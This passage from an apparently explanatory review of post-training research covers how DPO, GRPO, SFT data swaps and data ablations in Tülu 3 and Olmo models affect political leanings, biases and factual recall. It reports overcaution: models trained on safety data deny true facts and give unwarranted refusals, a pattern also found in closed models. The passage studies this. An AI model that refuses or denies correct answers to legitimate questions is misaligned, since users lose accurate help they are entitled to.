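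Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. Their comparison of the two three-stage paths doesn't quite isolate order, because only the last stage used the unbalanced data, so the paths also differ in which method used it. The two paths that end in GRPO make a better comparison. Both used the unbalanced data for GRPO, and they differ only in whether DPO on balanced data came first. GRPO amplified less when it followed DPO. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model put so much probability on its preferred answers that its samples are nearly all alike, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

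A further experiment started from eleven SFT models with different political leanings. Another round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed the leaning from every model. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. For some starting models, no mixture of data restored balance when training included GRPO.

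Liu and colleagues studied opinions and trained the models directly on answers to the questions they tested, so accidental damage to factual knowledge may work differently. But they found that the effect of a stage can depend heavily on earlier training, so an effect of DPO measured in one recipe may not hold in another. They also couldn't test what happens when SFT comes later, because every path needed SFT first to teach the model the answer format.

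### Swapping the tuning data

A different design tests whether a trait comes from the base model or from the tuning data. The question arose in research on cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reports little or no bias in base models and strong biases in their tuned versions, and links the biases to tuning. But comparing models before and after tuning can't rule out that tuning only revealed a tendency the base models already had.

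*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment that can distinguish between these explanations. The experimenters take two base models, each with its own instruction dataset, fine-tune each model separately on each dataset, and score the four resulting models on 32 biases. If the tuning data create the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores, whereas if the biases come from pretraining, models with the same base should. The paper concludes that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them.

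The same design could show which training step causes a model to lose facts. The percentages here are invented and give the share of known facts that each model loses.

| | Tuned on dataset 1 | Tuned on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 4% | 10% |
| Base model B | 5% | 11% |

Both models lose six more points with dataset 2 than with dataset 1, so the data are the main cause. If model B instead lost 5% with either dataset, dataset 2 would do more harm than dataset 1 only to model A. That could happen if dataset 2 contained many facts that were new to A but familiar to B, since Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts does the most damage. Testing only one base model would not reveal this difference.

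Lambert and colleagues trained several base models on the full Tülu 3 SFT data. On a set of contest maths problems, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 and the tuned Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. Models tuned on the same data can therefore perform very differently, though these scores don't show how much each model improved.

### Removing one source of data

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to leave it out. Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B SFT model four times, each time without one part of its data. The data included WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and "persona" data, which are maths, coding and instruction prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the point of view of invented people.

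| SFT data | MMLU | PopQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 62.1 | 29.3 | 46.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Without safety data | 62.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| Without WildChat | 61.0 | 28.9 | 45.2 | 75.8 | 95.2 |
| Without persona data | 62.4 | 29.4 | 48.9 | 76.8 | 93.9 |
| Without maths data | 62.2 | 29.5 | 47.1 | 64.1 | 93.5 |

Removing the safety data changed the MMLU score by only 0.1 and the PopQA score by 0.2. This is good evidence that the safety examples in this recipe did not reduce average factual recall. The large safety tax that Huang and colleagues measured came from training on safety examples alone.

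The evidence has limits. The table reports only average scores, and it includes one model for each dataset, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary with another random seed. Removing the safety data also shortened training by about 12%.

Murray and colleagues found a case that these averages would probably miss. Tülu 3's safety data include CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that the model should not simply go along with. Around 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened (for example, when James Watt invented the airplane), and each is paired with a response that corrects the mistake. The finished model also learned to deny true claims. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

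They then trained models on different versions of the data. The models denied fewer true facts when the researchers used fewer of these examples, added examples that accepted true inventions, or left out the rest of CoCoNot. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Because changing the data changed how often the models denied true facts, the experiment identifies the data as a cause of the denials.

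The denials probably don't mean that the model had lost the facts. They became less common when Murray and colleagues put other questions and answers before the test question, even if those examples had nothing to do with inventions. One style of question seems to trigger the denials. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, shows a similar pattern with sums. It answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?".

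### An experiment on safety data and facts

No study described so far fully tests whether the safety data in an ordinary recipe erase facts. A small experiment could do so with an open base model, an open SFT dataset and about 1,000 facts that the base model reliably gives when prompted with solved examples.

The researchers would train one group of models on the full dataset. For a second group, they would replace every safety example with a harmless one of similar length, so both groups would get the same amount of training. The replacements should contain no facts from the test and few facts that are new to the base model. Each group needs several models trained with different random seeds, because even models trained on the same data will differ.

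Every model would then answer the same 1,000 questions, and the researchers would count wrong answers and refusals separately. The averages might look like this, with invented figures:

| Training data | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safety examples | 940 | 35 | 25 |
| With harmless replacements | 962 | 35 | 3 |

Here, the safety examples turned 22 correct answers into refusals. The researchers would conclude that the safety data made the model refuse more, and they would have no evidence that it had lost facts. If the first group had instead given 57 wrong answers and 3 refusals, the safety examples would have caused 22 errors. The researchers would then ask those questions again with solved examples in the prompt, and afterward retrain both groups briefly on other facts. Errors that remained after both tests would be the most likely to reflect erased facts.

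Such an experiment is affordable. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B SFT model on 32 GPUs for six hours, or 192 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, training ten such models would cost about $3,800, and training ten 70B models would cost about $64,000.

Extending the test to DPO is harder because Tülu 3's preference data also contain safety prompts, and some of the responses came from the SFT model. If each group generated its own responses, their DPO data would differ. Using the same pairs for both would avoid this, but some responses would then come from a model that neither group had trained.

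### Dependence on open models

Comparing training stages requires developers to release the base model and every intermediate checkpoint, and removing or swapping data requires the datasets as well. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba has not released a base model for Qwen3 32B, so outsiders can't even compare the model before and after tuning.

As a result, much of the evidence comes from post-trained models released by the Allen Institute for AI. The OLMo 2 probe study, the work on effective rank after tuning, the tracing of habits to SFT data, and Becker and colleagues' comparison of the stages of Olmo 3 all used them. The institute's recipes share data, so a pattern found in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 could come from those recipes rather than from post-training in general.

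Published checkpoints can also have faults. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one size of Pythia because some of its supposedly different checkpoints had identical weights.

Murray and colleagues found unwarranted refusals and denials in closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI just by prompting them, but they could trace such behaviour to its training data only in Tülu 3. Only the developers of the closed models could retrain them without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour went away.
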